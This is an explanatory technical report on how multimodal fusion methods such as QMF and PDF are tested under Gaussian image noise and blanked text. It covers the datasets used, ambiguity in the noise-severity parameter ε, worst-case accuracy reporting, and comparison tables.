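# Average and worst-case accuracy of multimodal models under Gaussian image noise and blank text

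## The test and the models it was made for

A multimodal classifier is a machine-learning model that labels an example by combining several kinds of input, such as a photograph and a text. Each kind of input is called a modality, and the step that combines them is called fusion. Inputs in everyday use are often worse than the ones a model was trained on. For example, a photo may be grainy, or a caption may be missing half its words. Researchers who propose a new fusion method therefore often damage some inputs on purpose and measure how much the model's accuracy drops.

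One version of this check, now common in work on images and text, adds random noise to the images, replaces words with blanks, repeats the experiment several times, and reports an average accuracy and a "worst" accuracy. Two papers from the International Conference on Machine Learning made it familiar. *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called QMF (quality-aware multimodal fusion). *Predictive Dynamic Fusion* (Cao, Xia and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called PDF and kept the test almost unchanged. Both methods are designed to detect when one modality is degraded and rely on the other, which is why they were tested with degraded modalities.

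### From a photo and a recipe to one label

UPMC Food-101, a dataset used in both papers, pairs photographs of food with recipe texts, and the task is to pick the right dish from a list of 101. For example, if the photo shows a bowl of noodle soup and the recipe mentions rice noodles, beef broth and star anise, the right label is pho.

An image network turns the pixels into a list of numbers that describe the picture, and a final layer turns that list into 101 scores, one for each dish. A text network does the same with the recipe. (Common choices are ResNet-152 for the picture and BERT for the text, both trained beforehand on large general collections.) Each network could answer alone. In late fusion each modality keeps its own classifier, and the model combines only their outputs:

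$$f(x) = \sum_m w_m(x)\, f_m(x_m)$$

Here $x_m$ is the input from modality $m$, $f_m(x_m)$ is the list of scores from that modality's classifier, and $w_m(x)$ is the weight on those scores. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The model predicts the dish with the highest combined score.

Fusion is static if the weights are the same for every example. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, define static fusion as the simplest case, equal weights. Fusion is dynamic if the model computes new weights for each example $x$, written $w_m(x)$.

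An invented example shows how changing the weights can correct an answer. On the clean pair, the photo classifier gives pho 0.6 and ramen 0.3, while the text classifier gives pho 0.7 and ramen 0.2. With equal weights, the totals are 0.65 for pho and 0.25 for ramen, so the model correctly answers pho. When noise ruins the photo, the photo classifier gives pho 0.1 and ramen 0.8. Equal weights then give 0.40 for pho and 0.50 for ramen, so the model is wrong. With a weight of 0.2 on the photo and 0.8 on the text, the totals are 0.58 for pho and 0.32 for ramen, and the model is right again.

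Weights fixed at 0.2 for the photo and 0.8 for the recipe can fail when the recipe is damaged instead. If the photo is intact but most of the recipe is blank, the text classifier might give pho 0.1 and ramen 0.7, and the combined scores would then be 0.20 for pho and 0.62 for ramen. Classifying the dish correctly requires a photo weight below about 0.42 when the photo is ruined and above about 0.67 when the recipe is mostly blank. No fixed weight meets both requirements, but a weight that changes with the damage can.

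However, the model has to detect the damage without knowing the right answer. In the example, the ruined photo led to a score of 0.8 for the wrong dish, so a rule that favors the more confident classifier would have raised the photo's weight. In *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to weights that depend only on a classifier's own outputs because wrong predictions can come with high confidence. Much of the research on dynamic fusion is a search for a better signal.

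### How QMF and PDF choose the weights

Zhang and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both argue from a bound on the model's expected error. Write $\ell_m$ for the loss of modality $m$, a number that is small when its classifier puts high probability on the right label and large when it does not. For a convex loss, such as the logistic loss in Cao and colleagues' proof, the loss of a weighted mixture is at most the weighted mixture of the losses. Averaged over the data, each term of that mixture splits in two:

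$$\mathbb{E}[w_m \ell_m] = \mathbb{E}[w_m]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_m] + \mathrm{Cov}(w_m, \ell_m)$$

Static weights are constant, so their covariance with the loss is zero. If a modality's dynamic weight tends to fall when its loss rises, the covariance is negative, and the bound is lower than that of a static model with the same classifiers and average weights. The bound is higher than the static model's if the weight tends to rise with the loss.

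QMF computes its weights from an energy score, a measure of uncertainty based on the classifier's raw outputs, and its training includes a step that aligns uncertainty with loss. PDF bases its weights more directly on the loss. Because the true label is unknown at test time, Cao and colleagues train a small extra network to predict the probability each classifier assigns to it. A modality's weight rises with its own predicted probability and with the other modalities' share of the total predicted loss. Finally, PDF compares how peaked the two classifiers' outputs are and scales down the weight of the flatter one.

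Cao and colleagues present a second condition as separate from the first: a modality's weight should also rise when the other modality's loss rises. With two modalities, this repeats the first condition, because the weights sum to one and any increase in the photo's weight lowers the text's weight by the same amount. The second condition adds a requirement only when there are three or more modalities.

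The word "provable" overstates how far the theory applies to the noise experiments. A lower upper bound on the error does not guarantee a lower error. The step from training error to expected error also assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and a model trained on clean photos and tested on noisy ones violates that assumption. The theorem still offers a plausible mechanism, but experiments are needed to show whether the weights respond to damage.

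### The protocol, step by step

The experimenters first train the model in the ordinary way. Cao and colleagues train for 100 passes through the data, in batches of 16 examples. They also train the competing methods or reuse their published figures. The competitors include single-modality classifiers (photo only or text only), equal-weight late fusion, two older dynamic methods (TMC and DynMM), and concatenation, which joins the two lists of features into one and feeds it to a single classifier.

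The test then corrupts the inputs at a severity ε of 0 (no corruption), 5 or 10. It adds Gaussian noise, random values drawn from a normal distribution, to the pixels of images and depth maps. It applies blank noise to text, replacing random words with an empty placeholder. For audio, it adds noise at a chosen signal-to-noise ratio. Because these kinds of corruption differ, and nothing in the setup puts them on a common scale, an ε of 5 for images isn't equivalent to an ε of 5 for text.

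According to the captions of the main results tables, the noise affects 50% of the modalities. This is ambiguous. In a dataset of photo-text pairs, it could mean that only one input in every pair is damaged, or that half of all inputs are chosen at random, so some pairs have both inputs damaged and others have neither. Wei and colleagues, who reuse the setup, refer to 50% of the modalities in one place and 50% of the "multimodal samples" in another.

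The experimenters then repeat the procedure with different seeds, the numbers that start a computer's random number generator. Cao and colleagues use five seeds for every dataset, while Zhang and colleagues choose the number separately for each dataset. For each method, dataset and value of ε, the experimenters report the mean accuracy over the repeated runs and the accuracy of the lowest run, labelled "worst".

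The models almost certainly see none of this noise in training, though neither paper says so plainly. Zhang and colleagues imply it when they contrast their noisy inputs with "clean training data". Cao and colleagues are more explicit in a side experiment, for which they trained 50 models with different seeds and then applied noise at 0, 5 and 10 "during testing". The main tables use the same three severities and presumably work the same way. For comparison, *The More, the Merrier* (2025), a paper on aligning images, sound and text, says clearly that Gaussian noise was added to the images only during testing and that the models were not retrained.

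The timing matters because the test is easier for a model trained on the same kind of noise. In the second half of training, for example, Wei and colleagues add Gaussian noise of known strength to the inputs so that a small network can learn to estimate that strength. They limit this exposure by blocking the small network's training signal from reaching the parts of the model that process images and sounds. Even so, of their two corruptions, only salt noise (isolated extreme pixels) is absent from their method's training.

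### The datasets

UPMC Food-101 contains about 100,000 recipes, each with a picture. They were collected in uncontrolled conditions, so the photos and texts are often poor even without added noise. The test set has 21,695 image-text pairs.

MVSA consists of social media posts, each with a picture and a text, labelled by the sentiment they express. Zhang and colleagues test on only 519 posts, so each one accounts for almost 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, compared with less than 0.005 for each recipe in Food-101.

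NYU Depth V2 pairs colour pictures of rooms with depth maps rather than text. Each pixel in a depth map records the distance to the nearest surface, and the model has to identify the kind of room or indoor scene. Zhang and colleagues use NYU Depth V2 with 10 classes and SUN RGB-D, a larger collection of the same kind, with 19. According to *Bootstrapping Multi view Learning* (2026), the usual training and test sets of SUN RGB-D together hold 9,504 samples, and the collection draws on several older ones, including NYU Depth V2. Good results on both are therefore weaker evidence of generality than good results on two unrelated datasets would be.

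PDF added CREMA-D to the protocol and left out SUN RGB-D. CREMA-D contains recordings of actors speaking sentences in one of six emotional states (happy, sad, angry, afraid, disgusted or neutral), and the model identifies the state from the actor's face and voice. For this dataset, the test adds noise to both the video frames and the sound.

Cao and colleagues also run a three-modality test on PIE, a face recognition dataset with over 40,000 pictures of 68 people. For PIE they raise ε in steps of two and report one accuracy per step, with no worst-case figure. On CREMA-D they add a variant in which the strength of the noise changes over time, as it might in a real recording. They repeat the main experiment with salt-and-pepper noise (scattered black and white pixels) instead of Gaussian noise on the pictures, leaving the text corruption unchanged.

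### Where the test came from, and who still uses it

Systematic tests of damaged modalities are older than QMF. Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *MULTIBENCH*, assembled 15 datasets covering 10 modalities and included robustness tests in the benchmark. They matched the damage to the modality, using flips and crops for images, natural misspellings for text, and abbreviations for speech. They also damaged several modalities together, for example by removing a stretch of time from a recording. They plotted performance against the amount of damage and summarised the curve with two measures. Relative robustness is accuracy on the damaged data, and effective robustness is the rate at which accuracy drops, after adjusting for differences between models in accuracy on clean data.

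(One trap for readers who go from one paper to the other: Liang and colleagues use "late fusion" for joining the features of each modality before a shared classifier. In the QMF and PDF papers that is concatenation.)

MultiBench is a forerunner of the QMF test but apparently not its source, since Zhang and colleagues do not cite it. They credit earlier studies of trustworthy multimodal models by Han, Ma and their colleagues, and a 2017 paper by Xie and colleagues on noise in the training of language models. Their test is simpler than MultiBench's, with one generic corruption for each type of input and three severities instead of a curve. It is also much easier to copy into a new paper, which may explain some of its success.

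Gong and colleagues copied the test closely in 2025. Their method uses the stronger modality to train the weaker one to rule out labels, and they test it with the same 50%, the same ε, blank text and five seeds. In 2026 Wei and colleagues said they followed QMF, and ran the noise on MVSA and CREMA-D. Cao and colleagues took several of their comparison results from the QMF paper, and for MVSA the later tables by Gong and by Wei repeat those numbers for QMF and for plain late fusion. Reusing results saves computing time, but the comparison is fair only if every group damages the data in exactly the same way, because a difference in code between two groups would look just like a difference between two methods.

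Other papers from 2026 apply similar corruptions in different ways. *QA-MoE* (2026), on judging sentiment from video, adds Gaussian noise to the numerical features a network has extracted from sound and pictures, and sets whole words to zero with a chosen probability. It scales the noise to the spread of the features in the training set, which makes the severity setting easier to interpret than a bare 5 or 10. *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* (2026) replaces a portion of the features in all modalities at once with noise, and separately varies the number of features replaced and the strength of the noise. *InfMasking* (November 2026) describes adding Gaussian noise to the text, chosen because text is the most informative modality in that dataset. A supplementary test covers text and pictures on four datasets at five severities, and adds three corruptions that delete features or whole modalities.

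Fewer papers report worst-case accuracy than use the noise test. Zhang and colleagues report it, as do Cao and colleagues. Gong and colleagues give averages, with standard deviations in an appendix, and Wei and colleagues give a single accuracy for each setting. Outside this direct line of work, *The More, the Merrier* reports a mean and standard deviation over five runs, and *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep* reports an average over three seeds with a band showing the variation. Anyone who wants to compare the worst runs of the newer methods with those of QMF and PDF would have to repeat the experiments.

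## Gaussian noise on images

Anyone who repeats these experiments needs the exact recipe for the noise. For images, it is usually

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + n), \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $x$ is the original image, a grid of brightness values, and $n$ is a grid of Gaussian noise of the same size. The noise has a mean of zero, so it is as likely to darken a pixel as to brighten it. The standard deviation σ sets its strength. About 68% of the noise values lie between −σ and σ, and about 95% between −2σ and 2σ. The clip function replaces any result outside the allowed range with the nearest allowed value. For example, if brightness runs from 0 to 255 and σ is 20, a pixel of 100 will usually end up between 60 and 140, and a pixel of 250 that receives +12 becomes 255.

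### Details that change the strength

Some papers give the spread of the noise as a standard deviation and others as a variance, which is the standard deviation squared, and the two are easy to confuse. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) uses both words for a single parameter and tests values from 0.001 to 0.050 on pixels between 0 and 1. The strongest noise has a standard deviation of 0.22 and produces obvious grain if these values are variances, but it is faint if they are standard deviations.

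The effect of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ depends heavily on the pixel scale. Image files normally store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and many programs divide these by 255 to get a 0–1 scale. Before a photo enters a network, a further step often normalises the values by subtracting the average brightness of typical photos and dividing by their standard deviation. One unit on this normalised scale equals roughly 0.225 on the 0–1 scale. Noise with a σ of 3 is therefore invisible on the 0–255 scale but ruins the image on the 0–1 and normalised scales.

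A careful description of Gaussian noise states the pixel scale. *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) converts pixels to the 0–1 range and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.08. *Clustering and Token Denoising for Faster and More Robust VLMs* (2026) is harder to follow. Its formula clips pixels to 0–255, but it describes its σ values, from 0.1 to 3.0, as referring to a 0–1 range, on which σ = 1 "already produces clearly visible grain". On a true 0–1 scale, σ = 1 would turn about 62% of mid-grey pixels fully black or white, which is much worse than grain, while on a 0–255 scale hardly anyone would notice even σ = 3.

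With clipping, a black pixel can only get brighter, so its noise no longer has a mean of zero. At σ = 0.38 on the 0–1 scale, black pixels rise to about 0.15 on average and white ones fall to about 0.85, so strong clipped noise lowers the contrast. If a program stores the result as 8-bit integers without clipping, values can wrap around. For example, 260 becomes 4, which turns a nearly white pixel nearly black.

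A colour photo has three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Independent noise in each channel gives coloured speckles, while one shared noise value per pixel gives grey grain. At the same σ, shared noise is harder to remove, because averaging the three channels shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 1.7 but leaves shared noise unchanged. Resizing a photo after adding independent noise can also shrink the noise. For example, halving the width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels halves σ.

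### The ImageNet-C severities

ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark from 2019, contains photographs damaged in 15 ways at five severities each. Its Gaussian noise has standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 on a 0–1 brightness scale, or about 20 to 97 on a 0–255 scale.

Chen, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Redundancy-Adaptive Multimodal Learning for Imperfect Data*, applied these five levels to datasets of paired photos and texts. (They call the numbers variances and credit them to a later benchmark for object detection, but in ImageNet-C they are standard deviations.) Their own method, RAML, estimates the reliability of each individual feature instead of giving a whole modality one weight. They compared it with concatenation, with TMC, and with MD, an older dynamic method that weights each modality by its estimated probability of being right. In this test every photo receives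 noise and the text stays clean. Accuracy on Food-101, in percent, was as follows:

| Method | No noise | σ = 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 70.6 | 66.2 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 44.0 |
| TMC | 72.0 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 64.3 | 61.1 | 57.8 |
| MD | 76.0 | 72.3 | 69.3 | 64.9 | 59.2 | 52.0 |
| RAML | 78.6 | 76.2 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 69.8 | 66.6 |

The ranking depends on the noise level. MD beats TMC by about three points at σ = 0.08 and loses to it by almost six at σ = 0.38. A paper that tested only one of these levels could have found either method more robust, depending on which level it chose.

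RAML scored 66.5% when Chen and colleagues removed the photo altogether, so a photo with the harshest noise (σ = 0.38) barely helped it. MD did worse with the noisy photo than with no photo (52.0% against 58.6%). On N24News, a dataset of news articles with pictures, the noisy photo still helped RAML somewhat, which scored 45.7% with it and 41.4% without it.

### The unstated scale of ε

*Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* describes its image noise as having "zero mean with variance of ε". Taken literally, ε = 10 means a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.16. The paper gives no pixel scale and no rule for clipping or colour channels. Cao and colleagues also omit these details and, like Gong and colleagues, call ε only the "noise degree". *Calibrating Multimodal Learning* (2023), which shares several authors with *Provable Dynamic Fusion*, has nearly the same wording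 ("zero mean and varying variance") but uses values of ε from 0.5 to 2.5. Without a stated pixel scale, ε could mean very different amounts of noise.

The table below converts each plausible reading to a standard deviation on the 0–1 scale, where ImageNet-C runs from 0.08 to 0.38.

| Reading of ε | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, pixels 0–255 | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Standard deviation, pixels 0–255 | 0.020 | 0.039 |
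| Variance, normalised pixels | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Standard deviation, normalised pixels | 1.13 | 2.25 |
| Variance, pixels 0–1 | 2.24 | 3.16 |
| Standard deviation, pixels 0–1 | 5 | 10 |

Both interpretations of ε = 10 on the 0–255 scale give weaker noise than ImageNet-C's mildest level, and all the others give stronger noise than its harshest. If ε = 10 is a variance on the 0–255 scale, the noise is barely visible. On the 0–1 scale, a variance of 10 would turn about 87% of mid-grey pixels fully black or white.

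Research on removing noise from photos usually follows the convention in the second row. *Blind Universal Bayesian Image Denoising with Gaussian Noise Level Learning* (2019), for example, uses training noise with a standard deviation between 5 and 25 on a 0–255 pixel scale. A reader from that field would probably read ε = 10 as mild noise.

However, the published accuracies rule out mild noise. Cao and colleagues report that the photo-only classifier scores 64.62% on clean Food-101 and 33.03% at ε = 10. If "50% of the modalities" means that half the photos receive noise, which is one of its two possible meanings, then 33.03% is the average of 64.62% on clean photos and 1.4% on noisy ones. Random guessing among 101 dishes would score 1.0%. The same calculation for the video-only classifier on CREMA-D, which falls from 43.60% to 30.17%, gives 16.7% on noisy frames, about the same as random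 guessing among six emotions.

The two matches with random guessing are unlikely to be a coincidence, especially as the Food-101 figure comes from the QMF paper and the CREMA-D figure from Cao and colleagues' own runs. They suggest that the test adds noise to half of the images and that ε = 10 makes those images practically unreadable. Even at ε = 5, the implied accuracy on noisy Food-101 photos is only 4.8%. Noise of three brightness steps out of 255 couldn't lower accuracy that much. Either ε refers to the 0–1 or the normalised scale, or the code multiplies it by some constant before drawing the noise. The accuracies don't show which, because a classifier that fails at σ = 0.7 would score about as badly at σ = 3.

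The missing details also make it harder to interpret disagreements between groups. For plain late fusion on NYU Depth V2 at ε = 10, the QMF paper reports an average of 51.99%, while Cao and colleagues got 60.55% in their own run. The 8.6-point gap could come from the training, the noise or both. It is more than four times PDF's 2.0-point lead over late fusion in the same test.

### Reasons to use Gaussian noise, and objections

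According to *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025), Gaussian noise approximates the thermal noise of electronic image sensors and random disturbances during transmission. Another reason to use it is that the sum of many small independent disturbances is approximately normal.

Gaussian noise is also used for practical reasons. *ADMN* (2025), a paper on adapting a network to the quality of its inputs, cites its simplicity and irreversibility. The noise has a single parameter, takes one line of code to generate, and can be reproduced exactly with a fixed seed. It works on depth maps and radar data as well as on photos, and its strength can be increased smoothly from zero until it destroys the input completely. The error rate under Gaussian noise is also mathematically related to the distance to the nearest misclassified input, which is a different sense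 of "worst case" from the one used in this report.

The physical argument is weaker for the photos in these datasets. Cameras and phones filter and compress pictures before anyone uploads them, so the remaining noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel. Sensor noise also varies with the amount of light that reaches each pixel. Faults in recipe photos are usually of other kinds, such as blur, poor lighting, or showing the kitchen instead of the dish.

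Gaussian noise has equal power in coarse and fine patterns, but photographs have little power in fine patterns, so the noise hides texture and thin edges long before it hides large shapes. Fog and low contrast weaken the large shapes too. A model that ignores fine detail may therefore do well on noisy images and badly on foggy ones.

Other tests damage images in more ways. *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* also brightens, blurs and heavily compresses images. *Geometry of Uncertainty* (2026), which studies models that learn to control simulated robots from several sensors, uses seven kinds of damage. One covers part of the image, and another cuts it into nine tiles and shuffles them. A third, which the paper calls "hallucination", replaces the whole observation with a clean one from a different episode.

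The replacement test is especially relevant to dynamic fusion, because a weighting rule can learn to give grainy images less weight. A sharp photo of the wrong dish has no grain, so the model could identify it as misleading only by detecting a mismatch between the photo and the recipe. Success with Gaussian noise is therefore weak evidence that a fusion method can recognise misleading inputs in general.

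### Training on the noise

Another objection is that a model can learn to handle Gaussian noise without becoming more robust to anything else. The first half of this claim has strong support. *Defect Detection in Magnetic Systems Using U-Net and Statistical Measures* (2026) compares networks trained on clean or noisy images to mark defects in magnetic materials. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how much the marked area overlaps the true one. With test noise of variance 0.0001, a standard deviation of only 0.01, the network trained on clean images scored about 0.05 on one type of image, while the network trained on noisy images scored about 0.85. At variances of about 0.01 and above, however, the networks trained on noisy images also got much worse.

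Studies of ordinary photo classifiers have reached different conclusions about whether training on one type of distortion improves accuracy on others. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos et al., 2018) found that networks trained on one type of distortion could outperform people on that distortion and still fail on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise didn't even help with uniform noise, although the two look similar to people. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak et al., 2020) found that carefully tuned training with Gaussian noise improved results on many ImageNet-C corruptions that the network had never seen.

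*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) partly explains the disagreement. In its experiments, training with Gaussian noise made models more robust to corruptions of fine detail but less robust to fog and reduced contrast. A model's average over many corruptions can therefore rise while it gets worse at some of them. Noise training can help with other corruptions, contrary to the strong version of the objection, but a better score on Gaussian noise alone doesn't show that robustness has improved in general.

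In Chen and colleagues' experiments on photos and text, training a concatenation model on examples with a whole modality missing did little to make it more robust to noisy photos. On Food-101, accuracy was 66.6% with this training and 66.2% without it at σ = 0.08, and 43.9% and 44.0% at σ = 0.38. On N24News, the training added 3.5 points at σ = 0.38, but it also added 2.5 points without noise, so most of the gain was not specific to noise.

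QMF and PDF were apparently trained without noise, so this objection doesn't apply to their scores, though it does apply to comparisons with methods trained on noise. ADMN, for example, is trained on inputs in which each modality has a 50% chance of extreme Gaussian noise, which closely resembles the QMF test. If such a method came first in a Gaussian noise table, its training on noise might explain the result better than its fusion rule would.

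### Salt-and-pepper noise at the same ε

Salt-and-pepper noise turns each pixel black with probability ρ/2 and white with probability ρ/2, and leaves the rest untouched. It imitates dead sensor pixels and transmission errors. Neither the QMF paper nor the PDF paper says which ρ its severities of 0, 5 and 10 correspond to. The following accuracies are from Cao and colleagues' tables, some of them originally from the QMF paper:

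| Classifier | Clean | Gaussian, ε = 5 | Salt-and-pepper, ε = 5 | Gaussian, ε = 10 | Salt-and-pepper, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101, photo only | 64.6 | 34.72 | 50.75 | 33.03 | 36.83 |
| MVSA, photo only | 64.1 | 49.36 | 56.72 | 45.00 | 50.71 |
| CREMA-D, video only | 43.6 | 32.52 | 40.30 | 30.17 | 36.84 |
| NYU Depth V2, late fusion | 70.0 | 64.37 | 62.05 | 60.55 | 51.50 |

On Food-101 at ε = 5, the choice of noise changes the photo classifier's accuracy by 16 points. Gaussian noise does more damage in the first three rows, while salt-and-pepper noise does more in the last. Values of ε are comparable only within a single experiment.

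A method's advantage also depends on the type of noise. On Food-101 at ε = 5, PDF beats plain late fusion by 8.0 points under Gaussian noise (76.47 against 68.49) but by only 3.2 points under salt-and-pepper noise (81.21 against 77.99). The Gaussian results alone would therefore overstate how much dynamic fusion helps under salt-and-pepper noise.

In the QMF paper, even the ranking of methods changes with the type of noise. On NYU Depth V2 at ε = 5 with Gaussian noise, QMF scores 61.62%, ahead of TMC at 61.04% and MMTM at 60.37%. (MMTM lets the networks for the two modalities adjust each other's features during processing.) With salt-and-pepper noise, QMF falls to 58.50%, behind MMTM at 59.45% and TMC at 59.34%.

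These gaps are all between half a point and 1.3 points, and random variation could explain them. In Cao and colleagues' runs of QMF on the same dataset, the standard deviation between seeds was about 1.4 points under either kind of noise. Their runs also don't reproduce the reversal for TMC, which trails QMF under both kinds of noise. Their comparison doesn't include MMTM. So the evidence that the kind of noise changes accuracy is much stronger than the evidence that it changes which method is most accurate.

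### Noise on pixels and noise on features

Some experiments add the noise inside the model instead of to the image. They add it to the features computed by a modality's network, called its encoder, before the fusion module combines them. For an image $x$, noise $n$ and encoder $e$, the fusion module receives $e(x + n)$ when the noise is added to pixels and $e(x) + n$ when it is added to features. *MER-DG* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026) makes the same division between encoders and fusion to separate problems in one from problems in the other.

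Noise on features skips the encoder, so it tests only the later parts of the model. A photo network that collapses at the first sign of grain could still pass. The two kinds of noise also have different structures. For small pixel noise,

$$e(x + n) \approx e(x) + J n$$

where $J$ is the matrix that describes how each feature responds to each pixel. If the pixel noise is independent with variance σ², the resulting disturbance of the features has covariance $\sigma^2 J J^{\top}$. This means that some features move a lot, others hardly at all, and many move together. Independent noise added directly to the features has none of this pattern. With strong pixel noise, the approximation fails and the encoder can produce features unlike any it produced in training.

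A test counts as a pixel test if the noise is added to the images, even if the model works on stored features. Chen and colleagues train their fusion models on features extracted in advance by a fixed image network, but they describe adding the noise to the images, so theirs is a pixel test, unlike those in *QA-MoE* and *Before Fusion, Ask What to Keep*.

Features, unlike pixels, have no fixed range. A network can multiply all its features by ten and divide the next layer's weights by ten without changing any prediction, and noise of a fixed size is then a tenth as large relative to the features. This could distort a comparison involving MER-DG, which is trained with a penalty on any feature whose standard deviation across a batch of examples falls below 1. If a competing model's features had a standard deviation of 0.1, feature noise with σ = 0.5 would overwhelm them but leave MER-DG's mostly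 intact, even if both models had learned equally good features. Scaling the noise to the spread of each model's own features, as *QA-MoE* does with the spread in the training set, avoids this.

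## Blank text

Blank noise, which the protocol applies to text, began as a training aid. *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* credits it to researchers who, in 2017, blanked words while training language models and then tested those models on undamaged text.

### Blanks as a training aid

In *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) tried two ways to reduce overfitting in models that predict the next word of a text from the words before it. Such models overfit easily because most possible word sequences never occur in the training text, however long it is. Image classification researchers counter overfitting by rescaling or distorting the training pictures, and speech researchers mix in background sound, but text had no equally standard method. Blank noising replaces each earlier word with the placeholder "_" with probability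 γ. Unigram noising replaces it, with the same probability, with a random word drawn according to how often each word occurs in the training text. Both schemes leave the word to be predicted unchanged and make new random replacements in every pass through the data.

Other researchers had already erased random words during training, under the name "word dropout". Xie and colleagues added an explanation of why it helps, linking it to smoothing, the standard remedy for unseen sequences in older language models based on word counts. If "star fennel" never occurs in the training text, a counting model gives "fennel" a probability of zero after "star". Smoothing avoids the zero by mixing that estimate with the overall frequency of "fennel".

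Blank noising produces a similar mixture. Suppose a model predicts a third word $x_3$ from two earlier words, each of which is blank with probability γ. Its average prediction over all patterns of blanks is

$$(1-\gamma)^2\, p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) + \gamma(1-\gamma)\,\big[p(x_3 \mid x_1, \_) + p(x_3 \mid \_, x_2)\big] + \gamma^2\, p(x_3 \mid \_, \_)$$

With γ = 0.2, the prediction from both words gets 64% of the weight, each prediction from a single word gets 16%, and the prediction from no words gets 4%.

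However, this mixture appears only if the model predicts from many blanked copies of the same text and averages the results. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their theory calls for this, but they predicted once, from the undamaged text, because that worked well. If a model that only counts words predicts this way, blanking its training text would change nothing on average, because it removes the same share of the occurrences of "star" as of "star anise". The estimated probability of "anise" after "star" therefore stays the same. Unigram noising, by contrast, smooths a counting model even when it predicts once from undamaged text.

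Later papers also questioned or replaced the explanation. *Induced Model Matching* (2024) argues that adding noise only to the earlier words is justified in certain cases, such as when the replacement probability is constant and the replacement words are drawn by overall frequency. *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) instead interprets the noise as a form of Bayesian neural network and relates it to dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

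Blank noising produced modest but consistent gains. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, it lowered the larger model's perplexity from 77.5 to 75.5. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model chooses between, so lower is better. In English-to-German translation, blank noising raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 24.6 to 25.3. A refined scheme that chose both the words to replace and their replacements more carefully reached a perplexity of 73.4 and a BLEU score of 26.0.

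Xie and colleagues used blanks during training, whereas the models in the dynamic fusion test apparently train on clean text and are given blanks only afterwards. The fusion test may also blank every word, while Xie and colleagues used replacement probabilities of 0.1 and 0.25 when they examined how noise changes a model's predictions. Their results are evidence that blanks help to train a language model, but not that blanks are a good way to test a classifier.

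### The blanking rule

The QMF paper names blank noise but gives no probability for blanking a word. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-aware Cross-sample Enhancement for Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis*, give an explicit rule for their own version of the test, which they adapted from QMF and from a related method called EAU. For a severity ε between 0 and 10, it works as follows:

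1. Select each text with probability 0.5, independently of the others. Leave unselected texts unchanged.
2. In a selected text, go through the tokens one by one and replace each with probability ε/10.

Take the ten-word recipe "Simmer beef bones with star anise, pour over rice noodles", and assume for simplicity that each word is one token and that the replacement is an underscore. If the rule selects this text, the results might be:

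| Severity | Result |
|---|---|
| ε = 0 | `Simmer beef bones with star anise pour over rice noodles` |
| ε = 5, one draw | `_ beef _ with star _ pour _ _ noodles` |
| ε = 5, another draw | `Simmer _ bones _ _ _ pour over _ _` |
| ε = 10 | `_ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _ _` |

At ε = 5 the rule blanks five of the ten words on average, and between three and seven of them about 89% of the time. Which words remain matters more than how many. "Beef", "star" and "noodles" still suggest pho, while "simmer", "bones", "pour" and "over" could come from almost any soup recipe. A long recipe is safer than a short post because it is likely to contain more words that identify the dish. If any one of four words is enough to identify it, the chance of losing all four at ε = 5 is 1 in 16. With ten such words, the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 1,000.

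At ε = 10, every selected text is completely blank and every other text is intact. Across the whole dataset, the rule blanks an average of 25% of words at ε = 5 and 50% at ε = 10. Severity can't go above 10 for text, because the probability of blanking a word can't exceed one, whereas image noise can always get stronger.

Jiang and colleagues replace tokens, the units into which a text network splits its input. A common word is usually one token, but a rarer word may be several. If "anise" is two tokens, it stays intact at ε = 5 only 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a one-token word. Rare words are often the most informative ones in a recipe, so replacing tokens can do more damage than replacing whole words.

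Jiang and colleagues don't specify what replaces the blanked text. An underscore is an ordinary punctuation mark to BERT. BERT's general training also used a special marker for hidden words, and the network was trained to predict the words behind it. If the replacement were some other random token, the procedure would not be blanking.

QMF may use the same rule, but the published evidence is not enough to confirm it. On Food-101, the accuracy of the text-only classifier falls almost exactly by half, from 86.46% on clean recipes to 43.88% at ε = 10, as expected if the test leaves half the recipes intact and makes the rest useless. Any other way of ruining half the recipes would produce the same drop at ε = 10, but could differ from this rule at ε = 5. The same doubt applies to PDF.

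### Blanks compared with other damage to text

Blanking is only one of many ways to damage a text. The table applies several to the same recipe.

| Damage | Example | What is lost | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blanked words | `_ beef _ with star _ pour _ _ noodles` | Half of the words | A mark at every gap |
| Dropped words | `beef with star pour noodles` | Half of the words and their positions | Broken grammar and a shorter text |
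| Typos | `Simmer beef bnoes with star anise puor over rice noodels` | Some spellings | Unusual strings of letters |
| Shuffled words | `noodles star over beef pour anise with rice bones simmer` | Word order | Broken grammar, with every word present |
| Random replacement words | `the beef of with star said pour market and noodles` | Half of the words, with false ones added | Odd sequences, but no mark on the false words |
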